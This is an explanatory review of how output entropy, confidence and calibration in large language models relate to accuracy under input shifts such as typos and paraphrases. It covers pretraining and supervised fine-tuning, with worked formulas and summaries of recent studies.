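# Output entropy, overconfidence and the robustness of large language models to changed inputs

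## Entropy, confidence, calibration and input shift

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. To write a reply, the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next token. Output entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, so it is high when many tokens share the probability and low when one token has nearly all of it. Training usually lowers output entropy.

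One hypothesis is that output entropy is lowered too far, so that models become more certain than their accuracy warrants, and that this excess certainty makes them fail on inputs unlike their training data. This matters in practice because users misspell words, leave out facts and ask about subjects that developers never tested. If the hypothesis is right, developers could use entropy, which is easy to measure, to warn of such failures and perhaps to prevent them. A test of the hypothesis must distinguish low entropy, overconfidence and loss of accuracy, because each can occur without the others.

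### From logits to entropy

The network's last layer computes one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies are large: Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, put OpenAI's at 199,997 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11, and at temperature 2 about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.26. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so a model that always picks the most probable token writes the same text at any temperature.

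The entropy of a distribution is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10 for three options. The distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046 = 0.11 nats. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability.

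The entropy of a whole reply is the entropy of the first token, plus the entropy of the second token averaged over the possible first tokens, and so on to the end. Herbold and Lemmerich give the example of a prompt after which two different opening words each have a probability of 0.49. Adding up token entropies along a single sampled reply covers only the continuations of whichever word was sampled, and misses any uncertainty in the continuations of the other. Calculating the entropy exactly would require every possible reply, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample.

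Length makes the entropy of different replies harder to compare. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks exponentially as the sequence grows, so longer replies tend to contribute more entropy. The common correction is to divide by the number of tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines a model's entropy as the average token entropy within each response, averaged again over responses and prompts. This average can hide uncertainty about the answer. If a thousand-token reply contains one even choice between "yes" and "no" and 999 tokens that are certain, its entropy is only 0.0007 nats per token, even though the model is equally likely to give either answer.

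Conversely, entropy can overstate a model's uncertainty when the model has many ways of saying the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, even though the model now gives a probability of 0.9 to a single meaning. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing before applying the entropy formula, which gives 0.33 nats in the second case. To compute it, Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers and use a smaller language model to check, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. They labelled 300 generations by hand to test this step, and the smaller model was correct for 92.7% on one set of questions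 and 95.5% on another.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a model gives to the answer it selects. It is 0.5 for the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.98 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Confidence usually falls as entropy rises, but distributions with the same confidence can differ in entropy. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) has the same confidence as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but a lower entropy, 0.69 nats. A model can also generate a statement of confidence, such as "I am 90% sure". This verbalised confidence need not match the probability that the model gives to the answer.

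Whether a given level of confidence is justified depends on how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. Of a hundred answers with a confidence of 0.8, eighty should be right. Overconfidence is confidence in excess of accuracy. Both terms describe a model together with a set of inputs, so one model can be well calibrated on trivia and overconfident on contract law.

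The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Because the formula takes absolute values, a large ECE can come from either underconfidence or overconfidence. A model can also have a small ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, usually with the AUROC. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly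 chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Two other measures reward calibration and accuracy together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second version sums the squared differences over all the options, which makes it exactly twice as large when there are two options. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy loss or log loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Next-token training minimises this quantity. As Guo and colleagues note, its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so a model cannot improve its expected NLL by overstating its confidence. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for ways of adapting models, reports ECE,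 Brier score and NLL alongside accuracy, which is sensible because these measures respond so differently.

Low entropy is not the same as overconfidence. The table illustrates this for questions with two possible answers by comparing three models, each of which has the same confidence on every question.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) | ECE | Brier score | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
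| 98% | 98% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 98% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The two models with 98% confidence have identical entropy, although one is calibrated and the other is overconfident by 18 points. The overconfident model has the same accuracy as the calibrated model with 80% confidence, so its excess confidence has not reduced its accuracy. Its NLL is higher, however, at 0.80 against 0.50, and nearly all of it comes from the wrong answers. For each wrong answer, the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02, which adds 3.9 nats to the sum.

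The entropy equals the NLL in both calibrated rows and is 0.70 lower in the overconfident row. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) applies the same comparison to free text, which has too many possible outputs to sort into bins. It defines a model as entropy calibrated when the entropy of its generations equals its log loss. Entropy below log loss indicates overconfidence, whether the entropy itself is high or low. Equality is weaker evidence of calibration, because both quantities are averages and overconfidence on some texts can cancel underconfidence on others.

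Calibration is also ambiguous when a model samples its tokens at random, because it may answer the same question correctly on only seven attempts out of ten. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of calibration. Response calibration compares confidence with the correctness of one sampled reply, while capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, here 0.7. A confidence of 0.7 then has a perfect Brier score of zero against expected accuracy, but its score against single replies averages 0.21, the variance of an event with a 70% chance. Yang and colleagues prove that the two scores always differ by the variance of the reply's correctness. Calibration figures from studies that used different targets are therefore not directly comparable.

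### Kinds of input shift

An input shift is any difference between the inputs a model is tested on and those it was trained or calibrated on. Statisticians classify shifts by what changes in the joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) of inputs x and correct answers y. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the standard types. Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x), so the questions look different but their correct answers stay the same. In concept shift, the correct answer to the same question changes. Label shift changes how often each answer is correct, and sub-population shift changes the mix of groups the inputs come from.

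Covariate shift lets experimenters reuse the original answers. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a study of reasoning models, six of the seven families of rewritten problems preserve the answer. These include rephrasing, renaming, typos, distraction and a change of domain. The seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that no solution exists.

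Typos and rewording are the mildest shifts, at least to a human reader, because they don't change the content. New subject matter is a larger shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of work on natural language processing, describes tests in which a classifier trained on reviews of some products is given reviews of newly launched ones, or a translation system trained on edited prose is given noisy text from the internet. Text from a later period than the training data is a shift of the same kind. Other experiments change the context supplied with a question by removing a fact needed for the answer or adding a false or irrelevant one. The largest shifts involve a new task or language. The same survey describes experiments with Multilingual BERT, an early model trained on many languages. After further training on English examples of a task, it could do the task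 in languages with other scripts, but had systematic trouble transferring between languages with different word orders, such as English and Japanese.

It is often unclear whether a large language model's inputs have shifted from its training data. Developers seldom publish that data, and a corpus scraped from the web already contains typos, many languages and most subjects. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* pointed out in 2022 that, unless researchers control how the training and test data are related, a model may succeed on supposedly new input only because the input was not new. An experiment that shifts inputs relative to a known fine-tuning or calibration set is therefore easier to interpret than one that assumes its inputs differ from an unknown pretraining corpus.

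The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) describes robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" when the input changes. These are two different meanings, since a model that repeats the same wrong answer under every rewording is stable but not correct. The hypothesis about overconfidence concerns correctness, so the relevant measure is the fall in accuracy from original to shifted inputs.

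### How much accuracy rewording costs

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Meta, is the broadest recent measurement of how small input changes affect language models. It altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, without changing the answers. Word-level changes introduced typos, dropped small words, or split, merged or spaced out words. Padding put quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Augmentation added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. For paraphrases, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each question. A second model checked whether 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes had kept their meaning, and found five that had lost information needed for the answer.

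The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change in each group.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

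Rewording in the strict sense has little effect on most models' scores. Seven of the eight models that Romanou and colleagues tested lost 1.2 points or less when questions were paraphrased, and the two Llama 3.1 models gained. They suggest that GPT-4o, which paraphrased the questions, may have made them easier by using more standard language. If so, the small losses overstate how well the models would handle human rewording. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.7 points, but it also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, so paraphrasing itself may not be the cause.

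Damage to the words themselves causes larger losses, of 6.5 to 9.4 points, and the largest models lose only slightly less than the small ones. These figures come from severe tests. The default settings give every word an even chance of a typo, which is far more than most people produce, and the table lists only the most harmful change in each group. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos, 6.5 to runs of extra spaces and 0.2 to spaces around punctuation.

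The newest models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025, but a later model does no better. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to simulated keyboard errors when it reasoned before answering, 1.6 times its loss with reasoning switched off, although its accuracy on clean text was almost the same in both modes. Extra computation at answering time evidently does not remove the problem, and it made the problem worse for this model. Filler words did almost no harm in the same experiments.

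Average losses also understate how many answers change, because some go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into a part due to the question, which a model finds consistently easy or hard, and a part due to its wording. Wording accounts for about half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each condition once, so some of this share may come from randomness in the models' output.

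These experiments show that shifted inputs cause failures, but not why, and none of them measured entropy or confidence. In at least one case, the cause has no obvious connection with confidence. On a programming test, word-level changes made accuracy collapse almost completely because the models copied the damage into their code. When words in the prompt were split, the models split variable names too, so the programs would not run even where their logic was sound.

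### The hypothesis in three links

The claim that low entropy makes models fragile is a chain of three claims:

1. Training lowers a model's output entropy.
2. The lower entropy becomes overconfidence, because confidence rises further than accuracy does.
3. Overconfidence causes failures on shifted inputs.

A fall in entropy is easy to measure and harmless by itself, since a model that has learned more should be more certain. It does not explain why a model would become more confident than its accuracy justifies. Guo and colleagues proposed an explanation for image classifiers in 2017. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in them, but its accuracy on new examples may not rise to match. They found that a 110-layer network was substantially overconfident, while an older five-layer network was well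 calibrated. In language models, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell and calibration worsened together during reinforcement learning.

The last causal claim in the chain is the hardest to establish. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL got worse, so its classifications improved as its probabilities became less accurate. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so this result does not refute a claim about shifted inputs, but it does show that overconfidence does not always reduce accuracy. Overconfidence and fragility may also share a cause. Kumar and Mishra attribute many failures on unfamiliar data to spurious correlations, which are superficial patterns that predict the right answer only in the training data. A model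 that has learned such a pattern may be both very certain and very fragile, and raising its entropy would then make it less certain without making it less fragile.

The claim about failures also contains two questions that need different experiments. One is whether, within a single model, an answer is more likely to be wrong when entropy on that input is low. One would normally expect errors to be concentrated where entropy is high. The hypothesis holds only if this relation weakens or breaks down under shift, so that the model also gives wrong answers with low entropy. Testing this requires an entropy and an outcome for every input. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* gives one definition of the outcome, for problems that a model always solves in their original form. It labels a problem robust if no family of rewrites lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and spurious if some family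 lowers it by 25 or more.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, express the question about single inputs as a score, S(x) − λH(x). S(x) is the average change in the output distribution under small changes to the input x, H(x) is the output entropy at x, and λ is the weight given to entropy. A high score means the model is unstable on that input yet certain of its output. The definition captures this worry well, but their theorem that the score limits the risk under the worst small change is less convincing. The proof replaces the largest change in output with the average change, which is smaller, so the result is no longer an upper bound.

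The other question is whether models with lower average entropy lose more accuracy than other models when inputs shift. The answer can differ from the answer for single inputs, as temperature shows. If a model chooses between two answers and always gives the more probable one, a copy of it run at temperature 2 has higher entropy on every input except those on which the original was evenly split. The copy still gives the same answers under every shift and ranks the inputs from most to least certain in the same order. Entropy therefore predicts individual errors equally well in both models. Their average entropy differs, yet they fail equally often. Lower entropy can go with more failures across models only if the training that lowered it also changed which answer is most probable, or if the models sample their replies, so that the spread of the distribution affects what they write.

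## Pretraining: how next-token loss changes entropy and calibration

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The developer runs the network over a large body of text and adjusts its weights so that, at each position, the token that comes next gets a higher probability. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, that gives an entropy of about 10.8 nats. Pretraining lowers the entropy on ordinary text to a few nats, mostly because the network has learned which tokens are likely. The hypothesis holds only if entropy falls further than this learning justifies.

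### What minimises cross-entropy

Suppose that, after a certain passage, each token k comes next with probability q_k. If the model gives it a probability of p_k, the expected cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

L = −Σ_k q_k log p_k = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the text itself, which no model can change. KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p is from q. It is never negative and equals zero only when p and q are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the true probabilities, however uncertain the next token is. If a passage has one continuation 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the best model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its loss is 0.61 nats. The table compares this model with three others.

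| Probability given to the likelier continuation | Loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

The model that gives a probability of 0.98 has the lowest entropy, but its loss is almost double the minimum. If the training examples represent the true probabilities, minimising cross-entropy lowers the model's entropy only as far as the text is predictable.

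That proviso matters because of how training works in detail. Each step moves the logits against the gradient of the loss, which for the softmax function is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

Each position in the text has only one next token, so at each step the target is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. In the example, the gradient for the more likely continuation's logit is p − 1 in 70% of cases, which raises the logit, and p in the other 30%, which lowers it. These effects cancel on average when p = 0.7.

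They balance only if the training data contain the same passage, or passages that the network can't tell apart, with both continuations. Long passages seldom occur twice in a corpus, and a network with enough capacity can memorise the one continuation of each. The gradient p − 1 then never reaches zero. With two options and a gap of 2 between their logits, the model's confidence is 0.88 and its loss is 0.13 nats. Doubling the logits gives a confidence of 0.98 and a loss of 0.018 nats, and doubling them again gives 0.9997 and 0.0003. The selected token is the same throughout. On text that the network can memorise, more confidence always means less loss, even if it would be unjustified on new text.

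### Entropy and loss fall together

Training can easily remove uniform overconfidence on the training text, because the network can shrink all its logits at once by scaling down the weights of its last layer. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) uses this fact to relate entropy to loss. In any one context, the model's entropy is log Z minus the average logit under its distribution p, and its expected loss is log Z minus the average logit under the data distribution q, where Z is the softmax denominator. If every logit is multiplied by c, the derivative of the loss with respect to c at c = 1 is the average logit under p minus the average logit under q, which equals the loss minus the entropy. So if entropy is below loss, shrinking the logits reduces the loss, and if entropy is above loss, enlarging them does. Once training has converged, neither change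 helps, so average entropy must equal average loss on the training data.

Developers usually stop pretraining before it has fully converged, so a model's entropy might not equal its loss in practice. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models whose developers published the training text. They computed entropy and loss over about two million tokens for each model, from 70 million to 32 billion parameters, and found the two almost equal. Larger models had lower loss and correspondingly lower entropy, so a larger model's lower entropy is not by itself a sign of overconfidence.

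Together with the split of the loss into two parts, the identity also implies that a converged model's entropy exceeds the text's by the KL divergence. A model too small to fit its data should therefore be too uncertain. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models err mainly by giving probability to tokens that would not occur, and much less by giving too much to the most likely ones.

This is good evidence that next-token training does not make models overconfident in general, but it concerns only averages over training text. A model could satisfy the identity while being overconfident in some contexts and underconfident in others. A network that had memorised its whole corpus would also satisfy it, with entropy and loss both near zero, but could be badly overconfident on new text.

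### When test loss turns upwards

The classic example of a gap between training and test data comes from image classifiers. Guo and colleagues trained a network for hundreds of passes over a small set of images. At pass 250, a cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, improved both test NLL and the error rate. After that, test NLL worsened while the error rate continued to improve. They concluded that large networks can overfit in their probabilities without overfitting in their classifications.

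Other experiments by Guo and colleagues fit the explanation that the network keeps enlarging its logits on images it already classifies correctly. ECE grew substantially as they made networks deeper or wider, which gives a network more capacity to memorise. It also grew when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that holds the logits down. As they strengthened weight decay, calibration kept improving well after accuracy had peaked. They did not claim to have shown causation, however, and the trend did not last. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the improvement, and they suggest that network architecture plays a major part.

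The amount of data probably explains much of the difference between language models and Guo and colleagues' classifiers. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) notes that the older classifiers fitted small datasets completely, so reducing the training loss was very different from reducing the test loss. With massive datasets, the two are nearly the same. Developers of language models also tend to watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers often watch only the error rate. Language models can still behave like the old classifiers after many passes over limited text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that held-out loss began to rise after roughly 9 to 14 passes. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that accuracy on other tasks kept improving after such a rise.

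### Calibration over meanings

Users usually care about a model's answer rather than its next-token probabilities. If a model can word the same answer in twenty ways, calibrated probabilities for each token don't obviously make it calibrated about the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that base models, which have had only pretraining, should nonetheless become calibrated about their answers. They define a model's semantic confidence as the total probability of its most likely meaning. To estimate it, they sample 50 answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing and take the share of the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

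Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a simple adjustment would reduce a miscalibrated model's loss. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower the probability of every wording of its most probable answer, so that together they have a probability of 0.6, and scale up the probabilities of all other answers to match. Its loss would rise by log(0.7/0.6) = 0.15 nats on the 60% of questions where its most probable answer is right, and fall by log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 nats on the others. On average, its loss would fall by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated on a distribution of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind can reduce its expected loss there.

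The theorem alone doesn't show that real models are calibrated, because training may fail to find the adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that the network could easily learn. This is plausible for large errors, but the possible reduction in loss shrinks quickly as the gap between confidence and accuracy closes. A model with 98% confidence and 80% accuracy could reduce its loss by 0.30 nats per question, thirteen times as much as the model in the previous example. The argument therefore supports approximate calibration better than exact calibration.

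A further difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the eventual answer, it must adjust the probability of its first token, before it has written the rest of the reply. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this adjustment takes little extra computation if the network can already estimate, at each point in the reply, how likely it is to end with its most likely answer. The network should be able to do this for a simple factual question, but usually not for a long mathematical problem, because the final answer depends on reasoning that it hasn't yet written.

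They tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two trivia and factual datasets and two mathematics datasets. Each prompt asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, even those with less than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones.

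Base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many chains of reasoning for each school-level problem. The most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below its accuracy because many chains reached other answers. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence.

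Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to separate the effects of different training methods. The base model and a version trained on example replies, both trained to minimise cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version trained further on human preferences. Worse calibration after preference training or reinforcement learning fits the theory, because neither method minimises cross-entropy on text.

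In a separate experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of final answers that the original model would give. The original model was usually well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well, but its calibration was poor where the add-on predicted badly, which happened mainly with step-by-step reasoning. The add-on did not need to predict the correct answer, so the result does not simply reflect the models' accuracy.

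The theory's most important assumption for the hypothesis about shifted inputs is that the test questions come from the same distribution as the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining corpora are so large and diverse that a model may behave as if it had been trained on each test set. They also show that calibration on several distributions at once requires the network to distinguish them, since otherwise overconfidence on one could offset underconfidence on another. They consider TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, too unlike the pretraining data to meet the assumption, so miscalibration there would be consistent with the theory. Their experiments show that pretraining need not produce overconfidence on familiar kinds of questions, but they don't establish what happens on unfamiliar ones.

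### Rising miscalibration in a small model

In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) trained GPT-2 for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and repeated the run with five random seeds. At regular intervals, Durai measured the ECE of next-token predictions on familiar text (held-out Wikipedia text) and unfamiliar text (AG News, a collection of news articles). The table gives averages for each of the three phases into which Durai divided the training.

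| Training steps | Entropy (nats) | ECE, Wikipedia | ECE, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–1,500 | 1.354 | 0.0049 | 0.033 |
| 1,550–2,900 | 1.302 | 0.0058 | 0.040 |
| 2,950–3,000 | 1.296 | 0.0057 | 0.040 |

As the hypothesis predicts, entropy fell and calibration worsened in all five runs, and the absolute increase in ECE was larger on the news articles. But the effects were small. Entropy fell by 4% between the first two phases, ECE on news rose by 0.7 percentage points, and ECE on Wikipedia text stayed below 0.6 points throughout. The change of subject matter had a much larger effect than the additional training. Most of the miscalibration on news was already present in the first phase, when ECE was nearly seven times as high there as on Wikipedia text.

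Durai reports very small p-values for the increases, but these overstate the evidence because they come from comparisons across checkpoints, and successive checkpoints of one run are nearly identical. The agreement between the five seeds is more convincing, though it shows only that the result is repeatable in this setup.

The setup also may not represent pretraining well. WikiText-2 contains only about two million tokens, so the runs may have passed over it several times, which favours memorisation. Average entropy in the first half of training was 1.354 nats, surprisingly low for a network that starts near 10.8, so the runs may have begun from pretrained weights, which would make them closer to fine-tuning. Durai measured neither task accuracy nor the direction of the errors behind the ECE, so the experiment can't show that lower entropy made the model fail more often. Durai recommends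 considering an earlier checkpoint for deployment. Because loss was still improving as calibration worsened, such a checkpoint would have had slightly better calibration but worse predictions overall.

### Entropy over long generations

All the results so far concern short answers or predictions about human-written text. When a model writes a long passage, its own output makes up more and more of its input. The model never trained on this output, so a long generation is itself a kind of input shift. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, by Steven Cao, Gregory Valiant and Percy Liang, measures how entropy changes during such generations. Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles or stories, or a programming problem and the start of a solution. The models continued each text to a limit of 1,024 tokens. They then compared entropy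 at each step with the models' log loss at the same position in the human continuation.

Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text rose steadily and ended well above that loss. By this measure, base models are underconfident in long generations, and their text tends to become incoherent. The result is compatible with Zucchet and Linderman's identity, because they measured entropy after passages from the training data, where the model's earlier mistakes could not affect it.

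The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. A model occasionally produces an unlikely token, which becomes part of its input and makes the next prediction worse because the input is now less familiar. Even if a model's average KL divergence from the true distribution is only ε per step, the gap between entropy and loss at step t can reach ε + √(εt), which grows without limit.

Cao and colleagues used a simplified model to estimate whether scale will solve the problem. They assumed that generation goes wrong whenever the model emits a token that it saw only once in training, and that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. The chance of emitting such a token is then proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because a larger corpus also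 contains more rare items. For code, they measured α at about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33.

The measurements roughly agreed. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap shrank as models grew, with an exponent of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code. In the older ones, Llama 2 and Pythia, the exponents were about 0 and −0.2. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Three datasets are too few to confirm the proposed link with rare tokens, but they do show that excess entropy in long texts shrank slowly as base models grew, without the models becoming overconfident.

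Deployed models write long, coherent replies because developers reduce entropy by other means, such as sampling at a temperature below 1 and instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues found that both methods lowered entropy but raised log loss on human text, so the models became more coherent but gave less probability to some things that people write. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy fell too far, ending up below log loss. In the Qwen2.5 family, entropy fell more and loss rose more in larger models, but other families did not consistently show this pattern. Cao and colleagues prove that a model's entropy could in principle match its loss without raising the loss, by adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the model chose that token. This procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token in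 the vocabulary at every step.

Under their definition, a model is overconfident when its entropy is below its log loss, but they measure that loss on human articles, stories and code, which instruction-tuned models are no longer trained to imitate. Zucchet and Linderman found that, after fine-tuning on example replies, average entropy still matched loss on the fine-tuning data but no longer did on the pretraining data. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average for its most recent training data but not for the data it trained on earlier.

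## Supervised fine-tuning: when lower loss becomes overconfidence

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on prompts paired with suitable replies, to make it follow instructions (instruction tuning) or to specialise it in a task such as mathematics. The loss is still cross-entropy, but a fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, and each prompt usually comes with a single reply. Developers often go through the set several times, as *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes of many recent training pipelines.

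When a fine-tuning set has only one reply per prompt, a model minimizes its training loss by giving that reply a probability of 1. Suppose ten experts would answer a prompt in ten different but equally good ways, and the set contains one of their answers. A model that gives this answer a probability of 1 has zero loss and zero entropy on the example. A model that reproduces the experts' variety, giving each answer a probability of 0.1, has a loss and an entropy of 2.3 nats. In pretraining, similar passages with different continuations limit the model's confidence. A small fine-tuning set has few of these, and each additional pass over it pushes the model further towards the recorded reply.

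### Repeated attempts at MATH problems

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, studied how this affects a model that gets many attempts at a problem. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B to give final answers without any working, using 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and tested it on another 500. They measured pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. This measure matters when a program can check answers, as with code or formal proofs, because the user can then discard the wrong ones.

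| Passes over the training set | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training made the model's single answers more accurate but made 4,000 attempts much less likely to include a correct one. Pass@1 is the average probability, across problems, that the model gives to the correct answer. Pass@4,000 depends mostly on how many problems have a correct answer with a probability above roughly 1 in 4,000. So fine-tuning raised the average probability of the correct answer, but on many problems it lowered that probability below roughly 1 in 4,000. The larger Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern, with pass@4,000 falling from 84.2% to 65.9% over four epochs.

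On a single problem, raising pass@1 also raises pass@N. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, pass@1 is p and pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with p. Chen and colleagues use two problems to show how the measures can conflict. One model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on the first problem and 0 on the second, so its score is 50% however many attempts it gets. Another model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 on both problems. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@N is 1 − 0.9^N, which exceeds 50% at seven attempts and reaches 99% at 44.

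The example shows the value of hedging but not of calibration, because the hedging model is the more overconfident of the two. On each problem, it puts its remaining probability of 0.9 on a wrong answer, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 90 percentage points, compared with 50 points for the other model.

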